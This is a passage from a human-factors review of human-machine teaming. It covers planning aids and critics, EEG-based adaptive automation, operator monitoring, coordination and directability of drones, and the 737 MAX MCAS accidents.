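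An operator should also be able to set constraints. In one of McDermott and colleagues' examples, an operator locks the parts of a plan that must not change, such as the location of certain equipment, and the planner works around them. In another, the operator marks the regions where stealth is critical during a reconnaissance mission. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a responder who adds that the victim is wearing a red sweater, or that people have reported sightings in one part of the search area. The vision software and the route planner can use this information.

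All these requirements exist because a planner's model of the world is incomplete. Engineers call a system brittle when it does well in the situations its designers foresaw and badly in others. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, describe the usual "safety valve", which is to keep a person in the loop and expect her to apply her own expertise. This works only if she notices that the plan is bad.

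The research behind this part of MITRE's guide is narrow. Seven of its nine requirements for generating and evaluating solutions cite the same book chapter by Roth and colleagues on collaborative planning systems.

### Thirty pilots and four storms

A planner that speaks up early might help the operator by saving her time, or harm her by doing her thinking for her. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared the possibilities with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot replanned four flights that had run into bad weather. Ten pilots used each version of the software:

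- With the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on waypoints, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- The on-request version added a planner. The pilot could set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had the same tools, but the computer also proposed a route at the start of each case. It looked for one with no forecast turbulence or rain.

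The researchers recorded how many pilots plotted more than one kind of route, for example one north of the storm and one south of it.

| Pilots (out of 10) who plotted more than one kind of route | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |

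Pilots who received automatic proposals explored less than other pilots on the first two flights and more on the last two, although the difference on the Albuquerque flight was not statistically significant. They already had one route on the screen, so they had to plot only one more to count as having explored.

On the Portland flight, 18 of the 20 pilots who had the planner took its route, which passed north of the storm. Most looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine. Only two of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, and six chose one that stayed farther from the storm. The sketching pilots had to pick each leg of the route, so they zoomed in and saw how close the direct leg came to the forecast storm. Several then wondered aloud what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The computer's route was reasonable in this case, but the pilots who accepted it showed little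 sign of asking that question.

The planner treated the forecast as certain, and on the flight from Cheyenne its automatic version proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose this route, as did three with the on-request version and one with the sketching version.

Layton and colleagues treat this as a serious warning because the planner's design seemed to lead 40 percent of experienced pilots to a poor route. However, they report no significance test for the choice. A Fisher exact test, which suits groups this small, gives p = .30 for four pilots against one, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

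The pilots' spoken comments are more informative than the count. Those who chose the eastern route with the automatic version did more than obey the computer. Several had also plotted a western route and rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then returned to the computer's route without examining its risks in the same way. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. Nine of the ten pilots in this group had compared different kinds of route, so the number of alternatives a person looks at doesn't reliably show how well they were weighed.

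Making pilots do all the work also had drawbacks. On the flight from Oakland, four of the ten sketching pilots went south of the storm into a headwind, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel than going north. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind map. On the flight from Cheyenne, one sketching pilot went all the way around the storm and used 24 percent more fuel than the better western route required. The sketching pilot who chose the dangerous gap found it without any suggestion from the computer.

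A planner built today could avoid this mistake by accounting for the uncertainty of a forecast, but it would leave out something else that the pilot would have to notice. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should offer the best route on each side of a storm, because the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. This is a good argument for offering distinct plans, but they didn't test it. They also warn that pilots might consider only the routes offered and miss a better one that the computer had overlooked.

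### Recommending and criticising

The operator can also make her own plan first and have the machine look for faults in it. DRDC, the Canadian defence research agency, calls software that does this a critiquing system. It takes a description of the problem and the user's partial or finished solution, and returns a critique. McDermott and colleagues list critiquing as one of three ways a machine can broaden the operator's view, along with providing an initial analysis to get her started and suggesting further possibilities as she works.

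Layton and colleagues' sketching version calculated the consequences of a pilot's route but never objected to one, so their study did not test a critic and can't show whether criticising works better than recommending. It does show which mistakes a critic would have had to catch: the pilots flying from Oakland headed into a strong wind, and the pilot who flew round the storm missed a shorter route.

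A critic needs less knowledge than a planner, which DRDC considers a major advantage in open-ended work. To flag a route that passes within 20 miles of a growing thunderstorm, the software needs the route, the storm's position and one rule. It doesn't need information about how to plan a flight or how the pilot weighs fuel against comfort. On the flight from Albuquerque, pilots disagreed about whether to save a little time by going north of a storm or stay safer by going south, and there was no objectively right answer for a planner to find.

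But a critic can be as brittle as a planner. If Layton and colleagues had built one on the same model, which treated the forecast as certain, it would have raised no warning about the gap between the thunderstorms and would have flagged turbulence on the western route. They propose a separate function that warns the pilot when any route, including the computer's own, runs too close to a developing problem. This would have helped on the flight from Cheyenne, but only if the designers had thought to include the necessary rule.

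A critic is also an alert system, so the base-rate calculation applies to it. Pilots will learn to dismiss its objections if most are trivial, but if it rarely raises any, they may take a lack of objections as approval of the plan, even when the software has no rule about the danger they are flying into. The critic should therefore list what it has checked, just as the cockpit assistant shows that it has ignored the wind.

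A crew with three hours to San Antonio has time to sketch a route and then read the objections to it, but a responder whose drone will reach a drowning victim in 40 seconds does not. She is probably better off with two distinct plans already on the screen, each with a line below it stating what the planner left out.

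## Augmented cognition: adapting to the operator and to failure

Good alerts and distinct plans do not change how many tasks the operator has. If she has too many, the machine can help more by taking one over, and if she has too few, it can hand one back. Adaptive automation makes these transfers itself as the situation or the operator's estimated state changes, while adaptable automation leaves them to the operator.

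Suppose a responder is steering a drone's camera by hand when three alerts arrive. Adaptive software estimates that she is overloaded and takes over the camera. Adaptable software takes over only if she presses a button. A compromise is for the software to offer to take over and wait for her answer, as the software in the Army aviators' experiment did in its voluntary handoffs.

A drone that descends in mist also adapts, but it changes only its own behaviour, not the division of work. It needs sensors that measure the weather, whereas software that decides when to relieve the operator needs some evidence about her.

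### Measuring, estimating and adapting

Adaptive automation runs in a loop. Sensors or software collect evidence about the operator, a program uses it to estimate her workload or fatigue, and the machine shifts tasks or alerts when the estimate crosses a threshold.

Mental effort widens the pupils and changes the brain's electrical rhythms and the variation in time between heartbeats. An eye-tracker can record where the operator is looking. Because each signal also responds to other things (pupils also widen in dim light, for example), some researchers combine them. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, classifies workload from both physiological and behavioural data.

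Designers can also trigger adaptation without bodily signals. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) describes the first three kinds of trigger in this table. The fourth is the method used in the Army experiment, for which Vogl and colleagues modelled the workload of 192 task combinations in advance.

| Trigger | Example for a drone operator | Main weakness |
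|---|---|---|
| A critical event | A second drone reports a victim | The event may not overload this operator |
| Her performance | She misses two radio calls | Help arrives after she has started making mistakes |
| Her bodily state | Her pupils widen and her heart rhythm changes | The signals are noisy and differ between people |
| The demands of her current tasks | She is steering a camera and answering a call | The model ignores how well she is coping |

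Bodily signals are attractive because the machine can record them continuously, even when the operator is silently watching a screen and there is no performance to measure.

### The engagement index

The best-known formula for this purpose comes from NASA. Electrodes on the scalp record an electroencephalogram (EEG), a mixture of electrical rhythms, and software measures how much power lies in each band of frequencies. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, compared several ways of combining the bands and found that this one reflected engagement best:

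engagement index = beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power)

Theta covers roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second, alpha 8 to 13 and beta 13 to 22. Beta power tends to rise with alertness, and theta power with inattention. If an operator's beta, alpha and theta power are 12, 10 and 14 units, her index is 12 ÷ (10 + 14), or 0.50. If she relaxes and her alpha power rises to 16, the index falls to 0.40.

Pope and colleagues judged the candidate formulas by how well each one controlled a task that could switch between manual and automatic modes. Under negative feedback, the computer switched the task to manual when the index fell and to automatic when it rose, which should hold the index within a narrow range. Positive feedback reversed the rule and should let the index drift to extremes. Their preferred formula produced the clearest contrast between the two conditions.

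Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the work with 36 students because Pope and colleagues had only six participants. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and the software updated the index every two seconds. Tracking error averaged 11.07 under negative feedback, 8 percent lower than the 12.03 under positive feedback. Technical problems limited this result to 18 of the students. More importantly, the positive-feedback loop deliberately gave people the task at the wrong moments, so the comparison doesn't show that adapting to the index is better than leaving the task alone.

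Using the index to control a machine relies on large assumptions. One is that an alert operator is engaged with the task, when they may be worrying about something at home. Another is that higher theta power means lower engagement. Aricò and colleagues treat frontal theta as a sign of high workload, because earlier studies found that it rose with task difficulty. Freeman's electrodes were mainly farther back. Electrode position therefore matters a great deal, and an operator who is working very hard might conceivably score as disengaged.

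The loop also assumes that manual work is the right remedy for a low score. This makes sense when the pilot is bored, but at four in the morning it could mean giving manual control to someone who is falling asleep.

### DARPA's programme

In the early 2000s, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to build military equipment that used this kind of loop. Its Augmented Cognition programme, which popularised the older, narrower sense of the term, aimed to detect when a person's attention or memory was full and then change what information they received, when and in what form. One system from this work used sensors on people moving about outdoors to estimate their cognitive load and schedule their messages accordingly.

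Much of the related research was small in scale. In *Evaluation of an EEG-workload model in the Aegis simulation environment*, Tremoulet and Stibler report a test in which five people acted as identification supervisors in a simulated warship command system. They present the test as a first step towards a closed loop.

The programme left behind prototypes, methods and a research community. Kruse (2007), in *Operational Neuroscience*, wrote that researchers were about to move confidently from the laboratory into the field. Eighteen years later, Vogl and colleagues still considered it technically infeasible to turn raw, noisy bodily signals into a usable trigger, so their simulator used a model of task demand instead.

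### Does the timing of help matter?

In 2007 Wilson and Russell tested adaptive assistance with people operating simulated uncrewed aircraft. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, detected high workload from the operators' bodily signals and switched on assistance. Operators performed better with this assistance than with no assistance or with assistance at random times. The comparison with random assistance separates the benefit of the timing from the benefit of the help itself. Thresholds set for each operator also worked better than thresholds based on a group average.

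Aricò and colleagues studied 12 student air traffic controllers who were finishing three years of training in Toulouse. Each student first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic while wearing an EEG cap. Software learned which features of that student's brain activity distinguished the two and set an individual threshold. On held-out parts of the same recordings, this method classified 75 percent of the data correctly on average, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

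The students then managed two 15-minute scenarios that went from easy to hard. In one, the radar display changed whenever the workload estimate, averaged over 30 seconds, exceeded the threshold. It then showed only critical alerts, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, made collision warnings more noticeable and hid aircraft that weren't going to enter the controller's sector. In the other scenario, the software calculated the estimate but didn't use it to change the display.

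| Measure | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the adaptive display | More in hard traffic than in easy | .04 |
| Reaction times, adjusted for number of aircraft | Faster with adaptation | .045 |
| EEG workload estimate in hard traffic | Lower with adaptation | .04 |
| Workload as students rated it | No significant difference | .068 |

These results are encouraging but fragile. The researchers ran seven significance tests, and none of the results would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. The EEG estimate is also an awkward measure of success when it controls the display, because a screen with fewer aircraft might alter brain rhythms directly.

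More importantly, the experiment can't show that measuring the students' brain activity added anything, because it had no condition like Wilson and Russell's random help. Highlighting the aircraft that is calling seems useful at any time, so a display that always did it might have improved reaction times just as much. The experiment also adapted only the display, and the students kept all their tasks.

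### Johnson's meta-analysis

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) should provide better evidence because it pools experiments from 2000 to 2025. Each compared adaptive or adaptable automation with fixed automation or manual control. Johnson reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, adjusted for small samples. Positive values favour adaptation.

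| Outcome | Pooled g (approximate) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Not given |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.50 means that the average person with adaptive automation had a lower workload than about 69 percent of people without it.

Readers can't easily tell which experiments produced these numbers, because Johnson says that 35 studies qualified but does not list them. The paper has only 22 references, including Bainbridge's essay and Onnasch's meta-analysis, so at least 15 of the 35 studies are missing from the references. Johnson also discusses results from Park and colleagues (2018) and Wang and colleagues (2020), but the references include neither paper.

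Johnson also promises measures of how much the studies disagreed but gives no values for them. All three published intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the estimate, which would be a surprising coincidence given that different sets of studies measured the outcomes in different ways. Comparing adaptive systems with a mix of fixed automation and manual control can't isolate the benefit of adapting, because part of the gain over manual control comes from having any automation.

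Johnson also concludes, again without figures, that triggers based on the operator's state give the strongest benefits and triggers based on performance the weakest. One of the studies behind this view, by Sauer and colleagues, offers a plausible explanation. Johnson reports that performance triggers sometimes made people feel more anxious and tired, perhaps because a takeover after a mistake feels like a reprimand. Under high stress, people who controlled the transfers themselves used more active strategies and felt more confident, but the study found neither arrangement clearly better for performance on the main task.

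Until Johnson publishes the list of studies and their individual effects, the pooled figures are too uncertain to base a requirement on, and designers should treat them as a rough summary of a favourable literature.

### Keeping the loop stable

A controller can work badly even when its workload estimate is good. Suppose the software estimates the operator's workload on a scale from 0 to 1, taking six readings 30 seconds apart. One design automates a task when the estimate is above 0.70 and returns it to the operator at 0.70 or below. Another also automates the task above 0.70 but returns it only below 0.50.

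| Estimate | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | Manual | Manual |
| 0.72 | Automatic | Automatic |
| 0.69 | Manual | Automatic |
| 0.73 | Automatic | Automatic |
| 0.66 | Manual | Automatic |
| 0.48 | Manual | Manual |
| Switches | 4 | 2 |

With one threshold, the operator loses the task and gets it back twice in two minutes, although her workload has hardly changed. Each transfer gives her more to keep track of, so the automation could add to the workload it is supposed to reduce. The gap between the two thresholds prevents these repeated transfers. Engineers call this technique hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to stop the boiler from constantly switching on and off.

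The drawback is that the automation keeps the task for two minutes instead of one, so the operator spends longer out of the loop. If her workload settled at 0.55, a moderate level, she would never get the task back. Designers can add a time limit, after which the software offers to return the task.

The gap also has to be wider than the change in workload that the transfer causes. Suppose the task adds 0.25 to her workload. The software takes it over at 0.72, and the estimate drops to 0.47. This is below 0.50, so the software returns the task, the estimate goes back to 0.72, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely. In Freeman's experiment, frequent switching under negative feedback was a sign that the index was working, but in a cockpit it would be a nuisance. A better rule would predict the workload after the return, here 0.47 + 0.25 = 0.72, and keep the task automated until the prediction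 falls below 0.70.

Averaging the readings also makes the loop steadier but slower to respond. If workload jumps from 0.40 to 0.80, a 30-second moving average takes 22.5 seconds to reach 0.70. At Tempe, less than six seconds passed between the first radar detection and the impact. Such a loop can help prepare an operator for a busy period, but it is too slow to help in a sudden emergency.

### Watching the driver

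The measuring step is simpler in cars, because a camera can track where a driver is looking without interpreting brain activity. Uber installed such a camera after the Tempe crash. If the car had had one that night, set to sound an alert after three seconds of looking away, the alert would have sounded about three seconds before impact, which might have given the operator just enough time to respond. The camera would probably have helped more earlier in the trip, by interrupting the operator's habit of looking down.

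The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 phases in a requirement that new cars have systems to warn drowsy or distracted drivers. A warning alone doesn't change how work is divided between the driver and the car. Some cars also slow to a stop if the driver doesn't respond, which makes driver monitoring part of the automation.

Gaze-tracking cameras can misjudge a driver's attention. A driver may stare at the road while thinking about something else, or look away to check a mirror. Gaze is much better evidence that a driver could not have seen a hazard than that the driver understood it.

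### Objections and replies

Estimates of an operator's state often fail to carry over to another person or another day. Vogl and colleagues measured one feature of heart rhythm as a change from each aviator's own resting level. The average change differed by about 11 percentage points across the four conditions, but the standard deviation among aviators was 44 to 53 points. A single threshold for everyone would therefore have sorted aviators mostly by physiology rather than by condition.

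The usual response is to calibrate the software to each operator, and Wilson and Russell's results support this. Aricò and colleagues needed only six minutes of traffic per student, which seems reasonable at the start of a controller's shift but less practical for a responder who has just arrived at a riverbank. They calibrated the software shortly before the test, so their results don't show whether a calibration would still work the next day.

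Unrequested changes can surprise the operator, particularly when the estimate of her workload is wrong. Suppose she is overloaded 10 percent of the time and the software classifies her correctly 75 percent of the time in either state. In 200 readings, it would detect 15 real cases of overload and raise 45 false alarms, so three quarters of its interventions would be unnecessary.

Afergan (2014) gives two replies, drawn from work on planning drone paths. The system adapts only when it has high confidence in its estimate, and it changes only parts of the display that the user has no reason to monitor. Both seem sensible, though they limit how much the system can help. Offering a transfer and waiting for consent also avoids surprise, but it gives a busy operator one more decision to make, and an incapacitated operator can't consent at all. A machine could reasonably ask for consent when there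 is time for an answer, and otherwise act and announce what it has done.

Privacy problems are harder to solve through design. An employer who installs a fatigue sensor could use its records to discipline people, and heart or brain recordings might reveal an illness. The European regulation requires systems that monitor drivers to process data in a closed loop, delete it immediately afterwards and keep it from third parties. This is a good model for equipment that only issues warnings. However, immediate deletion can remove evidence that crash investigators need. The NTSB relied on the inward-facing camera to establish where the Uber operator was looking. For test vehicles, it seems fair to keep a short recording that investigators can open after a crash but managers cannot browse. Models of task demand avoid the privacy problem because they need no data from the operator's body.

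The remaining objection is that successful help may leave the operator with too little to do, recreating the problem Bainbridge described. Supporters reply that adaptive automation should return work when workload is low. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) apply the technique to this problem among air traffic controllers. But adaptive automation has not yet been shown to preserve skill. Johnson found only two studies that tested people's manual performance afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed support, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive support.

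### When the machine fails

The machine's condition can also change during a mission. McDermott and colleagues require it to degrade gracefully, losing function gradually enough for the operator to recover. Suppose a drone loses its satellite signal and starts to estimate its position from its camera and motion sensors. If the error grows by half a metre per second and the nearest obstacle is 20 metres away, the operator has 40 seconds to recover, which is plenty if she needs 17. If the drone instead handed her the controls when the signal disappeared, she would have to fly it before she knew what was wrong.

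Gradual failure helps the operator only if she can see it, so the drone should report the lost signal at once and show how large its position error has become.

McDermott and colleagues also want the machine to have several ways to recover from the same problem, so that one fault can't disable them all. If a drone can fly home or divert to another landing site, both options may depend on the satellite signal. Descending slowly where it is, using a camera to avoid people below, would be a separate option. Designers can check for shared dependencies by listing what each option needs and crossing out the part that has failed. It also helps to keep something in reserve, such as enough battery for the longest recovery route.

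The operator may be unavailable when needed. McDermott and colleagues require the machine to keep itself safe both in that case and when its information is incorrect. Uber's software met neither requirement at Tempe, where it sounded an alert and began to slow the car only 0.2 seconds before impact.

These two requirements can conflict because the system may wrongly register the operator as absent. If a driver bends down to pick something up and the camera loses her face, an immediate stop in a fast lane could cause a collision. It would be safer for the system to sound an alert, slow the car while searching for a gap, and then pull off the road, letting the driver cancel each step by responding.

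## Coordination: common ground, redirection and conflicting commands

An operator can understand a machine perfectly and still work against it. Suppose a drone's display shows that it is about to search section 4 of a river. The responder knows from the radio that a boat crew has just searched there, but the drone's software has no record of it, so the drone would waste ten minutes searching the section again even though its display is transparent.

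Coordination, the framework's third heading, means managing the dependencies between the operator's actions and the machine's. It comprises common ground, directability and calibrated trust. Common ground and directability determine whether the responder can correct the drone's information and send the drone somewhere more useful.

### Common ground

Common ground is the set of beliefs, assumptions and intentions that the partners share and keep up to date. It requires more than transparency, because information must also flow from the operator to the machine, and both sides must repair common ground when it fails.

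McDermott and colleagues describe common ground as a "two-way street". In their example, a planning tool has a window where the human planner and the software each list their three highest-rated threats. If the lists differ, the planner can see the disagreement before anyone acts. They also require the machine to keep track of its own role and the operator's, so that neither leaves a task to the other by mistake.

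The responder repairs the misunderstanding about section 4 by marking it as searched. The drone removes the section from its route and sends her the new route, which confirms that her message arrived, since the radio link might lose it. If the drone did not send replies, she would assume it had received even a lost message and stop checking, which would leave the team worse off than before.

Some signals are indirect. In another of McDermott and colleagues' examples, an operator puts her hands on a drone's controls, and the software infers that she is about to take over. The inference could save her a command, but she might only be moving the controller out of the rain. The software should display its inference and keep flying the drone until she moves a stick.

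### Working out what to share

Partners can't share everything, so designers need a way to decide what each must know about the other. Matthew Johnson's *Coactive Design* (2014) describes a method that he and his colleagues developed for this. It starts from interdependence, the ways person and machine rely on each other, and treats information as part of common ground only if those relationships make it relevant.

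The designer splits the job into subtasks and lists the knowledge, skills and resources each one needs. The designer then names a performer and possible supporters for each subtask, and gives each of them a colour.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask alone | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not always reliably | Could make it more reliable |
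| Orange | Has some of the ability needed, but not enough | Must help if it is to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Here are three invented rows for a drone search, with the drone as performer and the responder as supporter.

| Subtask | Drone | Responder | What the interface needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position in gusts | Green | Red: her corrections would arrive too late | No control for this subtask |
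| Tell a swimmer from a log | Yellow: glare causes mistakes | Yellow: she can check the video | A picture of the object, a known rule for when the drone will request help, and an answer that changes what it does |
| Choose which bank to search first | Green: it can fly a fixed pattern | Green: she knows of recent sightings | The planned route, and a way to mark an area as urgent |

The middle row shows how the requirements follow from the colours. The responder must see the object to judge it, which requires observability. Her answer is useless unless it changes the drone's behaviour, so the drone must be directable. She must also know that the drone will contact her when it is unsure, which requires predictability.

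Johnson derives the same three requirements for a robot that Terrence Fong built in 2001. The robot could steer around obstacles but couldn't reliably tell whether one was passable, so Fong gave the operator a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question.

The designer then swaps the roles. If the responder flies the drone by hand, the drone could support her by warning of a power line outside her view. Where neither partner is fully reliable, it is often useful to build both arrangements, so that one partner can try when the other fails.

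Each solution can create a new dependency. A guide dog makes up for its owner's lack of sight, but the owner then needs a way to direct the dog. Similarly, once a drone relies on the responder to check doubtful objects, it also relies on the radio link and on her having time to look. Designers therefore have to revisit the table after each change.

Johnson's team used the method in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013, in which operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. An operator can do little to help a robot keep its balance with that delay, so the team put a lot of work into reliable walking software. The operator could easily recognise a hose, so the team left that task to her. The team came first of the 26 that qualified, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from a single win how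 much was due to the method and how much to the programmers' skill.

The colours are also only as reliable as the designer's judgement. A designer who had marked Uber's software green for tracking pedestrians would have seen no need to tell the operator when the software kept changing its label for an object.

### Three ways to redirect a machine

Directability is the operator's ability to redirect the machine's resources, activities and priorities while it works. The operator can change a goal or constraint, call a plan the team has already prepared, or take manual control. The times in this table are rough guesses for a drone mission.

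| Method | Example | Time to give the command | Attention afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a goal or constraint | "Stay above 25 metres" | 10 to 30 seconds, plus replanning | A check of the new plan |
| Call a named plan | "Search both banks" | About 5 seconds | A check that the right plan has started |
| Take manual control | Fly with the radio controller | A second or two, if she is ready | Nearly all of it until she hands back |

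Changing a constraint lets the operator supply information the planner lacks and leave the details to the software. But constraints can have side effects. In the earlier example of a drone in mist, the camera couldn't reliably pick out a person from above 22 metres. If the responder orders the drone to stay above 25 metres, it can obey and complete a nearly worthless search. The drone should tell her that it can't both stay above that height and reliably detect people, and let her choose.

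Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed the "playbook" approach, based on the idea from team sports that a short call can start a rehearsed plan. The play "search both banks" might send two drones downstream from the bridge, one along each bank, and have them meet at the weir. The responder can call the play unchanged or change one detail, such as the starting point.

A play is quick to call because someone has already written it and the team has practised it. But an unforeseen emergency has no play, and a hurried operator may call the closest one even if it doesn't fit. Plays also depend on common ground. If someone has edited "search both banks" since the responder's training, the drones will carry out a different plan from the one she expects.

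Manual control gives the operator the fastest response when she already understands the situation, but it takes her attention away from any other drones she is supervising. In the earlier fan-out example, each drone could operate unattended for 48 seconds. If she flies one by hand for two minutes, each of the other four will go at least 72 seconds without the attention it needs.

The operator also has to know which commands will work at any given moment. Cleland-Huang and colleagues point out that people can plan from stale data or intervene after the machine has finished an action. Drone Response therefore switches buttons on and off as the mission changes. While a drone is searching, the responder can open its video, but the video button is inactive if the drone is flying home with its cameras off to save power. A short explanation beside the inactive button would help. Designers should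 never let this switching disable an emergency stop.

### When nobody answers

For a doubtful sighting, Drone Response compares the two scores described earlier, label confidence and reliability, with learned thresholds. If the scores meet the thresholds, the drone decides by itself whether to track the object or continue searching. If reliability is low, the drone asks a responder to confirm or reject the sighting. If nobody answers within the waiting period, the system logs the failure to respond and responsibility returns to the drone.

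The reliability score matters because confidence can mislead in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose sunlight glitters on the water and the software labels a log as a person with a confidence of 0.92. Based on confidence alone, the drone would start tracking the log. But a reliability score of 0.30 shows that the software has seen few images like this one, so the drone requests help instead.

The last step needs more thought, because a responder may be silent only because she is busy. Suppose the waiting period is 20 seconds and she is in the middle of a 30-second radio call. Her silence is not evidence about the object, and after 20 seconds the drone still has only the same poor image to go on. The log entry for "human failure to respond" is also rather unfair to her if the cause was five alerts arriving at once. Recording what else she was doing would be more useful.

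The drone can limit the damage by saving the picture and position, circling once and then moving on, but it should still accept a late answer. If it resumes its search at 5 metres per second and she confirms the sighting 40 seconds later, it will be up to 200 metres away and need up to another 40 seconds to return. That delay is tolerable in most searches. Adding a button marked "busy, hold" or sending the alert to a second responder would avoid it.

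Fong's robot had a similar rule. It made its own decision if the operator didn't answer in time, and the worst likely result was that it would get stuck on some rocks.

The rule is harder to defend for an action that nobody can undo, such as dropping the drone's only flotation device. But doing nothing can also be irreversible, because the victim may drown in the meantime. The best solution is to get the responder's decision in advance, as when she told the drone to drop the device if the boat crew hadn't reached the victim within 90 seconds. The drone can then follow her instructions even if she is too busy to answer.

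Without such an instruction, the drone should probably make the drop if no boat is nearby, since a mistaken drop only wastes a device. If a boat is a few metres from the victim, the drone should hold back and alert everyone it can reach.

### Lion Air 610

A harder problem arises when the operator and the machine control the same thing and give it opposite commands. Cleland-Huang and colleagues call this a tug-of-war and note that the machine will often win because it acts faster. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX.

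Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to this model. When the wing met the air at too steep an angle, which can lead to a stall, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was meant to operate only in manual flight with the flaps up. Pilots could tilt the stabiliser back with thumb switches, which is called trimming. They could also raise the nose by pulling on the control column, which moves a different part of the tail.

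On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test didn't reveal the error. According to the accident archive BAAA, a falsely high reading from a single sensor could trigger repeated nose-down trim.

The crew who flew the aircraft to Jakarta that night stopped the trimming by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. They landed safely, but their fault report left out both this step and the stall warning that had shaken the captain's control column throughout the flight. The next morning's crew took off with the same fault, and neither the flight manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS.

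The stall warning began as Flight 610 left the runway with 189 people on board. About five minutes later, with the flaps up, the captain and MCAS began repeatedly countering each other. MCAS trimmed the nose down for a few seconds, the captain stopped it by trimming up, and MCAS usually started again about five seconds after he released the switch. This happened 21 times in a little over five minutes, while the aircraft stayed at around 5,000 feet. Summing the times from the flight data recorder gives 96 seconds of nose-down trim by MCAS and roughly two minutes of nose-up trim by the captain.

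Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist and then read it aloud, while air traffic controllers kept sending new headings. A little over a minute before the end, the captain asked him to take over. The trim was then at about 5.4 units, where lower numbers mean a stronger nose-down push.

| Seconds before the recording ended | MCAS trims down for | First officer trims up for | Trim reached | Pull on his control column |
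|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | – |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 1 | Until the recording ended | – | – | – |

Before the crash, which killed everyone on board, the first officer answered 23 seconds of nose-down trim with 10 seconds of nose-up trim. He was pulling hard on the column, but he needed to press the thumb switch for much longer. Fortune (2018) noticed in the early data that the pilots countered less strongly in about the last 30 seconds. The published sequence of events includes no warning from the captain about how much trimming the aircraft had needed. When the first officer exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down, the captain, who was talking to air traffic control, replied that it was OK.

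The Seattle Times counts more than two dozen MCAS activations by the end of the flight and observes that the system kept re-engaging instead of ceding control to the pilots. It also reports that a warning light for disagreement between the two angle sensors didn't work on most customers' aircraft because of a software fault that Boeing had found in 2017 but not fixed.

The pilots had formal authority over MCAS but not much in practice. Their switches stopped it every time, and the previous crew had shown that the cut-out worked. But the pilots had to repeat the override every 15 seconds while several alarms sounded, and nobody had told them what they were overriding.

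### Ethiopian 302

On 10 March 2019, a false reading from the left sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes four successive activations. The engines stayed at take-off thrust, and the crew found it increasingly difficult and finally impossible to counter the nose-down trim with the column or the electric trim.

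This crew did use the cut-out switches, but doing so also disabled the thumb switches. That left the pilots with a hand-turned wheel, which they couldn't move against the force of the air at that speed. They apparently restored the electric trim shortly before the last activation.

The Ethiopian Airlines crew also had information that the Lion Air crew had lacked. On 6 November 2018, after the first crash, Boeing sent operators a bulletin directing crews to existing procedures for a false sensor reading. So telling pilots about a conflict doesn't guarantee that they can resolve it.

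Investigators disagree about the causes. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the Ethiopian final report attributes the accident to repeated nose-down commands that MCAS issued because of the false reading. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because the Ethiopian report had omitted them. The NTSB found that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It also called the report's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, since Boeing had informed operators four months earlier. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some of those involved think pilot performance played a greater role in the accident sequence than the design errors that created the conditions for it.

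The Ethiopian report should have covered the crew's performance in more detail. But the fact that a better crew might have survived is a poor defence of the design. Ordinary pilots, even when they are performing below their best, must be able to manage software that can push an airliner towards the ground because of one broken sensor.

### Auto-GCAS

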